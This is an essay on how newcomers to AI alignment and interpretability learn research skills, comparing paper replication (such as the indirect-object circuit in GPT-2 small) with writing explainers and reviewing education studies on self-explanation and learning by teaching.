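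Printing the token at the position the code reads would reveal the error immediately, since the token should be "to" in every sentence. Printing all eight logit differences instead of only their average would also reveal it, because two zeros would stand out.

The TransformerLens demo tells readers to set the library to put blanks at the start of a sentence if their sentences vary in length, but according to a comment in the arena-in-12-weeks code, the library already does this. The comment causes no problems with the eight sentences, which are all the same length, but it could mislead a student who adds one of a different length.

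Sometimes the error is in the material the student copies. Callum McDougall, who writes ARENA exercises, commented on someone else's published notebook that the tags marking where a model should put its output had all turned into empty strings. A notebook damaged like this might still run, but a student who copied the text would be testing the model on different instructions from the original.

### When each attempt takes ten hours

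All these mistakes are quick to find in GPT-2 small because each run is short. Rahtz had a much harder time reimplementing a 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, in which a program learns from human judgements about its behaviour instead of from a score built into the game. He expected this to take three months as a side project and thought that was a pessimistic estimate.

Things outside the project caused part of the delay, but he had also expected to spend much more of his time writing code. Getting the system to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as the initial implementation. One bug held him up for a couple of months. His code didn't rescale some of the numbers going into one of its two learning components, and the problem didn't show up in that component's accuracy. He found it almost by accident, after wondering why a small change to the inputs had helped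 so much. In another case he fixed a definite mistake and training stopped working altogether.

The project used 442 hours of GPU time and thousands of hours of CPU time, and cost about $850. Hardware prices have changed a lot since 2018, so that figure is a poor guide to what a similar project would cost now. The changes he made to how he worked should still apply wherever a run takes hours. At first he tried the most likely fix, waited overnight and tried the next one. He became more productive when he spent longer listing possible causes, sometimes for days, and ran an experiment only when it would distinguish between them. He also began keeping a detailed log of his thoughts and of what he wanted to learn from each run.

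Before starting a run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined it had failed, asked why, and fixed whatever came to mind.

Near the end he discovered that success could depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. When he ran three copies of a job that had worked, using the same settings, only one succeeded. Ngo warns that authors may have picked lucky seeds. Suppose a method works one time in three. An author who tries three seeds has about a 70% chance of getting at least one success to publish, while a replicator with equally good code has about a 30% chance of seeing three failures. It would then look as though one of them had made a programming mistake, even though neither had.

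Papers also can't always describe every important parameter and engineering solution in detail. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) found this a difficulty even with DQN, the game-playing algorithm that Rogers-Smith lists among the easier replications.

Work on alignment can be much quicker than this. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, zroe1 estimates that a junior person can establish how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours. The estimate is rough, and zroe1, who argues that funders should pay for such checks, doesn't say how many papers it is based on. But that much work would fit comfortably into four weeks, unlike Rahtz's project.

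### Explaining the gap

The demo's 3.55 is very close to the published 3.56, but much of that is luck. The eight individual values range from 1.7 to 5.8, so the average of another eight sentences could easily be half a point higher or lower. A student who got 3.1 would have replicated the result just as well, and could check whether the gap was due to chance by running a few hundred more sentences.

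Comparing the heads is more informative. Using fairly generic techniques, the TransformerLens demo found heads in all three main stages of the circuit. It even found some that push against the correct answer, which had surprised the original researchers. But this first pass missed a whole class, the backup heads. Wang and colleagues found that these copy the correct name only when the heads that normally do so are disabled. Patching one head at a time doesn't trigger the backups, because it leaves the other heads intact.

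The demo has a similar limitation for the layers between the attention layers. Patching them one at a time suggests that, apart from the first, they hardly matter. Wang and colleagues also found that the model could usually still do the task when they disabled any one of them, but not when they disabled all of them after the first. A student who only patched the layers one at a time would get a result that agrees with the paper, but could wrongly conclude that the later layers are unimportant.

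If the student's result still differs from the paper's, they should check that they used the same measurement, model, data and number of seeds before suspecting that the paper is wrong. Ngo suggests emailing the authors with specific questions when inexplicably stuck. A student who writes only "I can't get your result" leaves the authors to do the debugging. A better question for Wang and colleagues would be whether they averaged a head's activity over all their sentences or separately for each template. (They did it separately, since the same position can hold a noun in one template and a verb in another.) An author can answer that in one line, and a student has to understand the experiment fairly well to ask it.

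Sometimes a replication fails because of a flaw in the paper. zroe1 and colleagues had trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. zroe1 describes one of them, which had over 100 points on LessWrong, as mostly false, and says its statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation set-up. zroe1 doesn't name the paper in the post, so readers can't check this.

### Guided exercises and unguided replications

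A student working through a course knows that the answer exists. ARENA opens with structured exercises, which participants mostly work through in pairs. The exercises on Wang and colleagues' paper come with a notebook of solutions, and they lead from setting up the task through patching to a fuller replication. If a student's plot looks different from the one in the solutions, the student has almost certainly made a mistake. (The answers are not perfect either. The TransformerLens demo finds a head numbered L5H5 and later calls it L5H0, apparently a slip.)

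When an unguided replication doesn't match the paper's results, the mistake could be the student's or the paper's. Suppose the student thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper's claim is true and a 50% chance that their own code is correct, and that an error in either would produce a mismatch. They should then expect a mismatch 55% of the time and a false claim 10% of the time, so the chance that the claim is false after a mismatch is 10/55, or about 18%.

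Now suppose they test their code until they are 95% sure of it. If their result still doesn't match the paper's, the chance that the claim is false would be about 69%. These numbers are invented, and real bugs don't always cause a mismatch, but the example shows why a newcomer's first failed replication is such weak evidence about the paper. The most useful way to raise confidence in the code is to reproduce a result that nobody doubts. Someone studying the heads in GPT-2 small, for instance, should get a logit difference near 3.56 before trusting their code's results for any individual head.

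A student doing guided exercises doesn't have to judge how much testing is enough or which missing details matter, because they can check their work against the solutions and the exercise writer has filled in the details. But they learn the techniques much faster and are far less likely to get stuck for two months on a rescaling error. ARENA moves from guided exercises to replication. For the last week of its early 2026 course, it encouraged participants to choose a paper related to the material and replicate it, with teaching assistants still available. A newcomer working alone can follow the same order by doing the published exercises first and then replicating a paper for which nobody has written solutions.

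### Extending the result

Once newcomers have reproduced the original result, Ngo suggests they run the same algorithm on a new dataset or try small improvements. He tells them to log everything and to get comfortable with not knowing what "should" happen, which is the main change from the earlier steps.

A student could extend the replication by writing a few new sentences to test the simple recipe for the name task. The recipe drops every name that appears twice, so it gives no answer when both names do. The student could give GPT-2 small the prompt "John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" and see whether it still produces "Mary". If it does, the recipe doesn't fully describe what the model is doing, and the student can use the existing patching code to look for the reason.

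Researchers have extended the paper in larger ways. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) asked whether the circuit still explains the model's behavior when the prompt format changes. A model that still succeeds might use the same components in the same way, use them differently, or use other components. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied the same task in a model with a different architecture. They had to adapt the techniques, and found evidence that a single layer, the 39th, acts as a bottleneck.

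### Getting the number without the reasons

A student can get 3.55 and draw the right heat map by copying a solution, without knowing why the experiment is designed as it is. For example, Wang and colleagues disable a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences containing three different names, rather than with zero. The ordinary test sentences all repeat a name, so an average over them would still have carried the information that some name was repeated, and the head would not really have been disabled.

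Even a correct description of the whole circuit is weak evidence of understanding. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists heads by number, but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. The researchers were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

Larger choices, such as which task to study, are even further removed from the code. Wang and colleagues picked this task because it was linguistically meaningful and a simple procedure could solve it, and they hoped that explaining it would help researchers understand larger models and harder tasks. A researcher has to judge whether such a hope is reasonable before starting a project, but a replicator can skip this step because someone else has already chosen the task.

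Rahtz started his project to become better at research. After eight months, he thought his engineering had improved a lot but his research ability had hardly improved. He had come to believe that the harder part of research was finding ideas that were interesting but also concrete enough to pursue. He thought he might have gotten better at this by reading influential papers and writing summaries and critical analyses of them.

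## Which research skills each exercise trains

Rahtz divided what he had learned into engineering and research ability, which is too coarse to show a newcomer what to practise next. Neel Nanda, who wrote the TransformerLens demo and mentors interpretability researchers through MATS, gives a finer breakdown in his September 2025 guide to entering the field. He divides research into four stages and sorts the skills by how quickly people find out whether they used them well.

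### Four stages of research

Ideation is choosing a problem or area to work on. During exploration, the researcher has no firm hypothesis yet and tries to learn enough to ask the right questions. Understanding starts once they have a concrete hypothesis and want to know whether it is true. In distillation, they gather enough evidence to convince others and write up the result.

Nanda uses "distillation" to mean writing up one's own findings, not someone else's. Writing an explainer gives practice in writing up findings, but not in deciding what one's own experiments have shown.

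In Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small, ideation would be deciding to study how the model picks the right name, and exploration would be looking around inside the model before knowing which attention heads mattered. Someone who replicates the paper starts at the understanding stage, with a hypothesis others have already tested, while someone who explains it starts after all four stages are over. Both skip the period when nobody knows what is going on, which Nanda says often takes up more than half of a project.

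### Skills and their feedback loops

The first two columns of this table follow Nanda's list. He doesn't rate the two exercises, though he says that his suggested replications give practice in techniques such as activation patching. The other ratings are inferences from the steps in each exercise.

| Skill | Time to feedback (Nanda) | Replication | Explainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and running experiments | Minutes to hours | Yes (Nanda) | No |
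| Interpreting one result | Minutes to hours | Yes | Partly, using the author's results |
| Finding subtle bugs | Days to weeks | Yes | No |
| Designing experiments | Days | Little before the extension | Little |
| Judging whether results support a conclusion | Days | Partly | Yes, if the writer checks the reasoning |
| Understanding the field's ideas | Days | Partly | Yes |
| Exploring without getting stuck | Days | Only if the results don't match | Little |
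| Writing clearly for others | Weeks | Only with a write-up | Yes |
| Choosing the next experiment or giving up | Weeks | Partly, while debugging | No |
| Recognising bad ideas without trying them | Weeks | Little | Partly, if the writer asks why the source matters |
| Coming up with good questions | Months | No | No |

How quickly feedback arrives depends on the project. For small interpretability experiments with short runs, Nanda tells newcomers to aim for a new plot every few minutes. Rahtz often had to wait overnight, so even ordinary debugging was slow. Feedback on writing also varies in speed. A writer who watches someone read a draft can learn within an hour that a paragraph is confusing, while one who posts it and waits for comments may never find out.

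The table also doesn't show how much the skills gained depend on effort. A student who copies code from a solution notebook gets little practice at finding bugs, and a writer who paraphrases a paper one paragraph at a time never has to judge its reasoning.

### Why Nanda puts writing later

Nanda recommends spending at most a month on the basics. In that time, a newcomer programs a small language model from scratch, learns the main interpretability techniques and works through selected ARENA exercises. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After each project, they spend at least an hour working out what went wrong and what they would change. They then move to sprints of one or two weeks, dropping each project at the end of its sprint unless it is going very well.

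Choosing good problems and writing up results become priorities only in this last phase, and Nanda treats a write-up as a bonus until then. He reasons that people learn by doing something and getting feedback, so they learn skills with short feedback loops much faster, and those skills give them a better base for learning the slow ones.

The arithmetic supports his view. Four weeks contain 20 working days, enough for four to 20 of his small projects. In that time a newcomer might learn hundreds of times whether a piece of code works, but only four to 20 times whether a project was worth continuing. If it takes three months to find out whether a research question was good, they won't find out in those four weeks.

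Nanda advises newcomers to work around skills they lack. For example, someone who can't yet choose a good question can extend a published paper or get a question from a mentor.

The same list could support the opposite conclusion, since a skill that takes months of feedback to learn may be one to start on immediately. Nanda partly agrees, and tells newcomers to look for chances to develop research taste from the start. But he thinks taste is much faster to learn from a mentor, and many beginners don't have one. He also warns that novices tend to become confident in a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one. His guide, which he calls deliberately opinionated, doesn't compare people who followed this order with people who followed another.

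Nanda's case for delaying write-ups doesn't fully apply to explainers. A three-day practice project may produce nothing that other people need to know, so polishing an account of it would be a poor use of time, whereas an explainer starts from a result that somebody already considers worth explaining. His warning about people who spend months reading papers before they write any code is more relevant. A newcomer who wants to do interpretability and begins with a long explainer could easily make the same mistake.

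Even so, the first month he recommends includes something close to a private explainer. He wants newcomers to read at least one paper carefully and in full, write a summary, and be able to say what problem it addresses and what motivated it. This takes much less time than writing for other readers, and it trains some of the same skills.

### Two kinds of starter project

Nanda distinguishes starter projects that mainly test a hypothesis from those that mainly explore. Replicating and extending a paper is his main example of the first kind. One paper he suggests claims that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. Another used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. He suggests replicating these probes on a more modern model, seeing how well they work in new settings, and trying to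 break them and, if they break, fix them.

In an exploratory project, the newcomer tries to understand a model or a phenomenon. For example, Bartosz Cywiński has trained models that each have a secret word, and Nanda suggests trying as many methods as possible to discover it. The newcomer might question the model, vary the prompt or look at its activations. They aren't told which method will work, but they can find out fairly quickly whether they have the right word.

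Nanda tells newcomers to do some projects of this second kind because they are often less familiar with it. These projects also teach a different habit about when to give up. In exploration, he recommends switching to another approach after two hours without learning anything, and considers it fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. He also warns against switching so often that one never learns to get unstuck. Someone replicating a sound paper has good reason to persist for much longer, because they know a working version exists. Rahtz was right to keep looking for his bug, but a researcher who persisted as long with an untested idea could waste a year.

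A newcomer who only does replications may therefore become good at making things work without learning when to stop trying.

### Choosing the question

Picking a source is the one choice that replicators and explainers make, and it doesn't teach them much about picking research questions. A good paper to practise on has a known answer, few interacting parts and, ideally, code that runs, while a research question is good when its answer is unknown and would change what other people do next.

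The two exercises also give different feedback about the choice of material. A replicator who chooses badly gets stuck and learns that the paper was too hard. Kwa learned from his explainer that he should have explained the work of a less fluent writer. Neither lesson helps much in judging whether the original author was right to spend months on the problem.

For example, Nanda still thinks the techniques in Wang and colleagues' paper are worth learning, but he lists this style of research among the field's past fads. Once researchers had found the circuit, meaning the components responsible for a task, they often had no obvious next step, and he no longer thinks finding another one is enough for a new contribution. A student can match the published numbers without learning any of this, and a writer can repeat the hope stated in the paper that it would help explain larger models without asking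 whether it did.

Extending a paper gives some practice at choosing a research question. Testing the refusal result on a new model is easy because the student can reuse the same data. Testing whether a single direction also controls some other behaviour, such as flattery, is harder because the student has to decide what counts as flattery, write examples of it, and say in advance what result would disprove the idea. The student is then forming their own question, although the paper supplies the method and most of the framing.

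Nanda also recommends studying the experiments in papers one admires to work out what made them effective, which would fit into either exercise. For example, a student could stop after reading Wang and colleagues' description of the name task, write down the experiment they would run next, and compare it with what the researchers did. The comparison takes minutes, but it only shows whether the student agrees with the researchers, who may have chosen badly.

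### The case that explaining is research

The table doesn't list coming up with questions or running experiments among the skills that writing explainers trains. Some researchers would disagree with where this draws the line between explaining and research.

In a comment on *Call For Distillers*, one researcher weakly disagreed with treating distillation as a separate activity from original research. Both involve reading something, being confused and gradually becoming less confused, but original researchers may not bother to write down that process. Someone who sets out to explain a text may also notice that it contains a mistake or is simply wrong, and noticing this is original research. The commenter had spent their first few months in the field writing unoriginal explanations and thought it was a great way to learn.

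Spencer Becker-Kahn, who comments as carboniferous_umbraculum, agreed and suggested where the distinction came from. In mathematics or a hard science, the usual unit of work is an original result, which may be badly written but is hard to dispute, so discovering a result and explaining it naturally seem like separate jobs. He thought conceptual alignment research was more like a long, messy discussion in which people make, dispute, clarify and retract arguments. A clarification is one more contribution to that discussion, so it is hard to say what makes "distilling" special.

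The argument that writing an explainer trains research skills is most convincing for work like *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An explainer of that work needs examples, and any example the writer invents could turn out to be a case where a proposed training method fails.

Wentworth believed that Mark Xu had explained other people's ideas with the aim of doing technical research later. He called this a good strategy and expected it to become common.

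But the argument shows only that an explainer can turn into research. A replication can too, as zroe1's group found when they tried to reproduce results that turned out to be weak. A newcomer needs to know how often this happens and what makes it more likely.

### When an explainer finds something new

In his explainer, Kwa questioned why Wentworth's argument needed several decisions, and this brought out a reason missing from the original post. But he accepted step 1 as a well-known result and paraphrased it without the mixing condition.

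Rewriting an argument in a different form can create this kind of doubt where the original wording doesn't. Becker-Kahn did this with another researcher's post about the geometry of neural networks. The post related two things at a point where the loss, the measure of a network's error, is as low as possible. One was how sharply the loss curves when the network's parameters change. The other was J, a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. Becker-Kahn worked through the calculation in his own notation and got, at such a point,

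curvature of the loss = Jᵀ H J

where H describes how the loss curves as the outputs change. The post had claimed that the curvature was a constant times JᵀJ. This is true if the loss is the squared error, because H then has the same effect in every direction. It isn't true in general.

Suppose, for example, that a network has two parameters and its two outputs, a and b, are equal to them, so JᵀJ weights both directions equally. With a loss of a² + b², the curvature is 2 in each direction, as the post's claim requires. With a loss of a² + 10b², the curvature is 2 in one direction and 20 in the other, so it can't be a constant multiple of JᵀJ.

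Becker-Kahn was writing a critical comment, but a careful explainer would have had to do the same calculation. He also recognised the post's "key result" as a standard fact in differential geometry, which someone without his background would probably have missed. Thornley could check claims about coherence against the original theorems. A newcomer who knows only the text they are explaining can still find contradictions in it, but it is much harder for them to notice that a result is already known or that an assumption is missing.

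How much a writer learns also depends on the source. Another commenter on Wentworth's post assumed that distillers should start work only once there was some confidence that the original claims were correct. This makes sense for readers, who don't want a clear explanation of a mistake, but writers are least likely to discover anything in the safest sources. Someone who hopes to learn research by explaining should pick a recent argument that few people have checked, and accept that the explainer may turn into a critique.

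*The benefits of distillation in research* proposes that an explainer can also produce new ideas by restating a problem so that different mathematics applies to it. The post gives the example of detecting when a network meets data unlike its training data. This could be reframed as noticing when a matrix describing the network's internals has changed too much. Tools from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents that can't settle on a single set of probabilities, might then help. The post also suggests that knowing where to look for such tools is what people mean by research taste.

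The example describes only what might happen. A new framing becomes a discovery only if the borrowed tools solve something, and somebody has to do the mathematics to find out. Nanda's idea of taste is also broader, because it includes predicting whether the problem is worth solving. Explaining many ideas may well help a writer notice that two problems have the same structure, but a newcomer writing a first explainer has little to draw on.

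### Replicating a paper and then teaching it

Callum McDougall combines the two exercises when he writes new material for ARENA. He starts with something concrete, usually a notebook of working code, replicates the main results until he understands them, then turns his notebook into exercises.

During the replication, he writes explanations to himself between the blocks of code. When he doesn't understand something, he works it out and writes down the answer, often in shorthand that he polishes later. He also comments his code heavily, which makes him describe what each part is for. By the end he has a working experiment and a rough explanation of it.

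He then goes back through the notebook as a student would. He divides up the exercises by asking which ideas he needed for each piece of code, and tries to test one idea at a time. Places where he got stuck often become hints.

His work on three sets of exercises shows what this second pass adds.

- For Wang and colleagues' paper, he wrote several versions of path patching, which measures the effect of one component along a particular route through the model. Some became complicated, so he looked for the simplest case and made that the first exercise.
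- For Anthropic's work on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, he found an important calculation hidden inside a function for drawing plots. He moved it into an exercise of its own. Someone who merely ran the notebook would have seen the plot without having to think about the calculation.
- For function vectors, which are activations that can make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms, he first extracted the vector in one run and inserted it in another. He then realised that the software could do both in a single run, and drew a diagram to clear up his own confusion. The diagram and the change both went into the exercises.

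Writing coding exercises based on a paper makes it harder to reproduce a result without understanding the method. For example, a writer who asks students why Wang and colleagues replace an attention head's output with an average instead of zero needs to know the answer. The exercises also make it harder to publish a convincing explanation that contains a mistake, because students have to write code that works. If they follow the instructions and get a different result, there is a mistake in the code or the explanation.

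The same idea can work for a mathematical argument. Kwa could have written a short program to test step 1 as stated. It would give three options random payoffs between 0 and 1 in each of two worlds, then check whether every efficient option was the best choice under some set of weights. The claim would have failed in one draw out of twelve on average, so a hundred draws would almost certainly have exposed the problem, even if he hadn't suspected that a condition was missing.

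McDougall's method gives less practice in exploration and ideation, because he starts with published results and the exercises lead students back to them. He does have to judge what is worth teaching, and he prefers active research areas. He decided against exercises on causal tracing, an influential technique, partly because its area had become less active and partly because it required carefully following an exact procedure with few distinct ideas. Making these choices is closer to choosing a research question than anything in a plain replication, but he still bases them on what students will learn.

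The method also takes a lot of time. In all three cases, McDougall did most of the first replication in one very intense weekend, but he had advantages that a newcomer won't have. He had already heard a talk on Wang and colleagues' paper and explained it to bootcamp participants, and he could put questions to some of the researchers behind the function vectors paper. The hints, diagrams and polished solutions took additional time. A newcomer who spends a working week on them could have done between one and five of Nanda's small projects instead.

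Beginners who follow McDougall's advice to borrow code wherever possible may end up with a good tutorial but very little practice at debugging. The advice makes sense for a course writer who wants good exercises quickly, but beginners should write the central part of the experiment themselves and borrow only the rest.

In a less time-consuming version, the newcomer could replicate one claim, keep the explanatory notes, and turn only the two or three most confusing steps into exercises for a friend to try. In a four-week project, that should leave a few days for an experiment whose result the newcomer doesn't know.

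## What experiments show about learning by explaining and by reproducing

Most ratings in the skills table are inferences from the steps in each exercise. Education researchers have tested some of them, usually on schoolchildren or undergraduates who spent less than an hour explaining a text or a problem. Experiments on reproducing published results seem much rarer. The main classroom study described here measured how hard students found the task, but not how much they learned.

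### What an effect size means

Because every study uses its own test, researchers convert the results to a common scale. An effect size is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

g = (average with the activity − average without it) / standard deviation

Suppose one group explains a text to themselves and averages 65.5 points on a test, while a control group averages 60, and the standard deviation is 10. Then the effect size g is 5.5/10 = 0.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the first group does better than about 71% of the control group. But a randomly chosen member of the first group would still score lower than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 35% of the time.

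If the standard deviation were 5, the same 5.5 points would give an effect size of 1.1. An effect size compares a gain with the existing differences between learners, so a large one doesn't mean that anybody learned something useful.

### Explaining to oneself

Self-explanation means working out why a step follows, or how a new fact fits with what the learner already knows. In a typical experiment, Lin and Atkinson had college students study pictures and animations of the heart and blood vessels. After each one, some students answered a question, such as how the blood vessels work, while others got an empty box for notes. Those who answered questions did better on a 20-item multiple-choice test.

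*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of such experiments, which Bisra and four colleagues first published in 2018. The meta-analysis averaged 69 effect sizes from 5,917 participants, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and the average was 0.55. The size of the benefit depended on what the control group did.

| What the control group did | Number of effect sizes | Average g |
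| --- | --- | --- |
| The same task with no extra explanation | 41 | 0.67 |
| The same task with a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
| The same task with another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| A mixture of these | 15 | 0.46 |

The second row suggests that producing an explanation teaches more than reading a good one. But the benefit over a control group that used another study technique was less than half the benefit over one that did nothing extra. The lower figure is more relevant to someone choosing between an explainer and a replication, because both are demanding activities.

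Some of the benefit may also come from spending longer on the material. In a 1994 experiment by Chi and colleagues, 13- and 14-year-olds read about the circulatory system and either explained each line or read it twice. Those who explained learned more, but they also spent almost twice as long on the text. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis didn't report how long each group took. The average effect was 0.72 in the 16 studies where the explaining group took longer and 0.41 in the five where the times were equal, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

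In a 2012 experiment on elementary school mathematics, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson prompted one group to explain and gave another group extra problems to solve, so that both spent about the same time. The groups did about equally well. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the newcomer's choice, because it compares explaining with doing more of the task. However, its participants were children rather than would-be researchers, and solving another arithmetic problem is very different from replicating a paper.

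*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains from self-explanation on tests taken immediately afterwards, but much more limited evidence of gains in ordinary classrooms or after a delay.

Bisra left out studies in which people explained the material to someone else, so her figure of 0.55 doesn't measure the effect of writing an explainer. The figure applies equally well to the notes that McDougall writes between blocks of code while he replicates a paper. Anyone doing either exercise can get this benefit by stopping regularly to explain the last step to themselves. They may not need a teacher to write the questions, because in an online experiment with 126 adults, Bisra found that general prompts led to better short answers than prompts about specific content or no prompts. The prompts made no detectable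 difference to how much people could recall freely.

### Explaining to other people

Keiichi Kobayashi's 2019 meta-analysis, *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching*, combined 28 studies whose control groups only studied the material. People who studied it expecting to teach it did better than the control groups, with an effect size of 0.35. For people who then taught it, the effect size was 0.56.

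Expecting to teach seems to matter a great deal. *Interactive Learning Effects of Preparing to Teach and Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2024) combined 39 studies and found a benefit of 0.48 when people knew in advance that they would teach. When they found out only after studying, the benefit was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. A newcomer should therefore decide to write an explainer before reading the paper closely. Someone who picks a paper they have already studied may have missed much of the benefit.

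Following this advice has no downside, but it is based partly on comparisons between studies that also differed in other ways. Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction* that several individual experiments tested for the same pattern and didn't find it, probably because they had too few participants.

Unlike someone teaching a lesson, someone writing a blog post gets no questions while explaining. Lachner and colleagues reviewed 25 articles on explaining to an absent or imaginary audience and found worse results for writing than for speaking. In one experiment on logical reasoning, students who explained the material on video remembered more than students who restudied it (an effect size of 0.43), but students who explained it in writing did not. In another, on combustion engines, students who spoke were better than students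 who wrote at applying what they had learned to new problems (an effect size of 0.67). Writers may do worse because they have less of a sense of talking to someone. They used fewer words like "you" and "I", but the evidence that this explains the difference is mixed.

Explaining to an imaginary reader may be worse than explaining to oneself. Lachner and two colleagues had trainee teachers read texts on educational technology and write explanations. The trainees were better at applying the ideas when they had written for themselves than when they had written for a fictitious student, with an effect size of 0.59. In a laboratory version with medical material, neither kind of writing was better than doing nothing relevant. Lachner and colleagues suspect that the participants knew too little about the subject to write anything useful. Newcomers could have the same problem if they try to explain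 a paper before learning the basics.

### Writing as a way to learn

*Do students learn what they teach when generating teaching materials for others?* (Ribosa and Duran, 2022) examines a task closer to writing an explainer. It combines 62 comparisons from 23 articles in which students made materials, such as videos or texts, for other people to learn from. The average effect size was only 0.17, and students who wrote texts benefited considerably less than those who made visual or audio-visual materials. Students who made teaching materials learned significantly more than students whose activity wasn't expected to help much, but not significantly more than students who used another good method.

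Kobayashi argued in *Learning by creating teaching materials* (2023) that this average mixes different kinds of comparison. Some of the students didn't know that anyone would learn from what they made. Some of the control groups studied in order to teach, which Kobayashi considers part of making teaching materials. If he is right, these comparisons understate the benefit of the whole process. Even so, the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect that people learn more from writing an explainer than from another demanding exercise.

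The estimate for writing in school lessons is somewhat higher. *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments with pupils from first to twelfth grade. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a summary for teachers, the experiments involved 6,235 pupils, the writing ranged from brief notes to developed arguments, and the average benefit was 0.30. The control group did no writing to learn in about three-quarters of the experiments, and less than the other group in the rest. The benefit was similar on tests of remembering, understanding and applying the material.

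One study in this group, by Hand, Hohenshell and Prain, did ask for explainers. All 73 tenth-graders wrote a 500-word textbook article explaining a biotechnology topic to younger students. Half then wrote a newspaper article that expanded on their ideas, while the others spent the same amount of time copying from the board or doing worksheets. The students who wrote twice did better on the next test (effect size 0.70) and again eight weeks later (1.09). These effects are very large, but each group had only two classes, so some other difference between the classes may account for part of them. The result still suggests that rewriting an explainer for a different audience could be worthwhile.

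Other experiments suggest ways to learn more from an explainer:

- Ribosa and Duran found that students learned more when they couldn't look at the source while making their materials. This supports closing the paper and reconstructing the argument from memory.
- Lachner and colleagues describe an experiment in which students read two texts about engines. They understood more if they explained after the first text than if they waited until they had read both, apparently because explaining showed them what they hadn't understood while they could still do something about it.
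- In another experiment they describe, students who received feedback on their written explanations of solar cells were better at applying the ideas than students who received none. The feedback seems to have worked by making the explanations hang together better.

A newcomer could follow all three by drafting from memory after reading each section of a paper, checking the draft against the paper, and showing it to a reader early enough to revise it.

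### Explaining a method is different from using it

Most of the experiments on teaching an absent audience used material about how something works, such as why a siren's pitch changes as it passes. Explaining usually made no difference when people were learning how to do something. Adults who explained on video how to putt a golf ball or shoot a basketball did not get better at it. University students who taught the material in a video about electric circuits were no better at assembling a circuit.

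In one experiment on finding faults in circuits, explaining helped only students who knew little to begin with. Three more experiments with the same materials did not replicate this benefit. In two of them, students who explained a worked example over a webcam to someone who only listened did worse than students who studied it again.

These results suggest that explaining activation patching is a poor way to learn to use it. Running the technique requires a series of practical decisions, which a writer can describe without making. But explaining can help people who are also practising. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found that prompts to explain improved people's ability to carry out mathematical procedures, at least on immediate tests. In many such experiments, learners explained steps while solving problems, whereas the people who taught an absent audience usually did so after studying.

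### Ninety-three students and three papers

For *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), Storks, Yu and colleagues asked 93 students, mostly graduate students at the University of Michigan, to reproduce a result from a recent paper. The students were taking an introductory course in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. Each student received one of three papers and ran its code on its data, which is the weakest form of replication.

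Finding suitable papers was difficult. The researchers considered 24 and could accurately reproduce the results of only three within a reasonable time on a single GPU. Others took too long to train, had incomplete instructions, wouldn't run on the university's computers, or gave different results from the published ones. At that rate, a newcomer with the same constraints who picked three papers at random would have about a one-in-three chance of picking at least one that worked.

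On the papers that the researchers had already checked, the students' results were on average within 3% of the published numbers. Setting up the code and data took the students anywhere from under an hour to nearly 30 hours, compared with about two hours for the researchers. Clear instructions helped the students most. The obstacle they mentioned most often was missing information about which software versions the code needed. They also complained about data that was hard to get, unclear instructions and bugs in the original code.

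They therefore spent much of their effort getting someone else's software to run. This is useful engineering practice but teaches little about the paper. AI coding assistants have probably reduced the time it takes.

More skilled students had a somewhat easier time. The best predictor of a short set-up time was how well students thought they had understood an earlier assignment, in which they had built a language model themselves, but this accounted for at most 18.5% of the variation. Storks and colleagues concluded that authors' efforts to make their work reproducible matter much more than the student's skill. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because it comes from relating set-up times to the kinds of information that students called helpful, and for one of the three papers this explained only about 15% of the variation.

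Students also answered multiple-choice questions about the paper's motivation, methods and results. Their scores had no significant relation to how long they had spent on set-up. If struggling with the code had taught them a lot about the paper, those who struggled longest might have scored higher. They may have started with a poorer understanding and caught up, but Storks and colleagues didn't test students' understanding beforehand and had no control group that only read the paper, so the study can't show whether reproducing a result teaches more than careful reading.

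In an unpublished experiment listed by Lachner and colleagues, university students learned about photosynthesis from a simulation. Those who received direct instruction understood more than those who had to solve problems, and recording a video lesson after the problem-solving made no difference. The evidence is limited, and a biology simulation has little in common with a machine-learning paper, but the result fits the advice to do guided exercises before an unguided replication. It is also a reason not to assume that adding an explainer to a replication will improve it.

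### How far these results apply to newcomers

The experiments on explaining were mostly very short. Of the 42 effect sizes in Bisra's meta-analysis with a known task length, only six came from tasks longer than two hours. Kwa spent about three days on his explainer. In that time, a writer can go back to the source, talk to the author and rewrite confusing paragraphs, all of which might increase the benefit. But they might also spend most of that time polishing sentences about an idea they already understand.

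The participants also differed from aspiring alignment researchers. Bisra notes that some learners explain things to themselves without prompting, and that these learners tend to be more successful. People who choose to study alignment in their spare time may well do this already, in which case an instruction to explain would help them less than it helped the average undergraduate.

These studies differ most from alignment research in what they tested. A student who can apply the principles of a combustion engine to a new question has learned something, but the teacher already knows the answer and the textbook is right. None of the studies tested whether people could find an unstated assumption like the one in Kwa's explainer or recognise when to abandon an idea, and none followed up on whether participants later produced good research.

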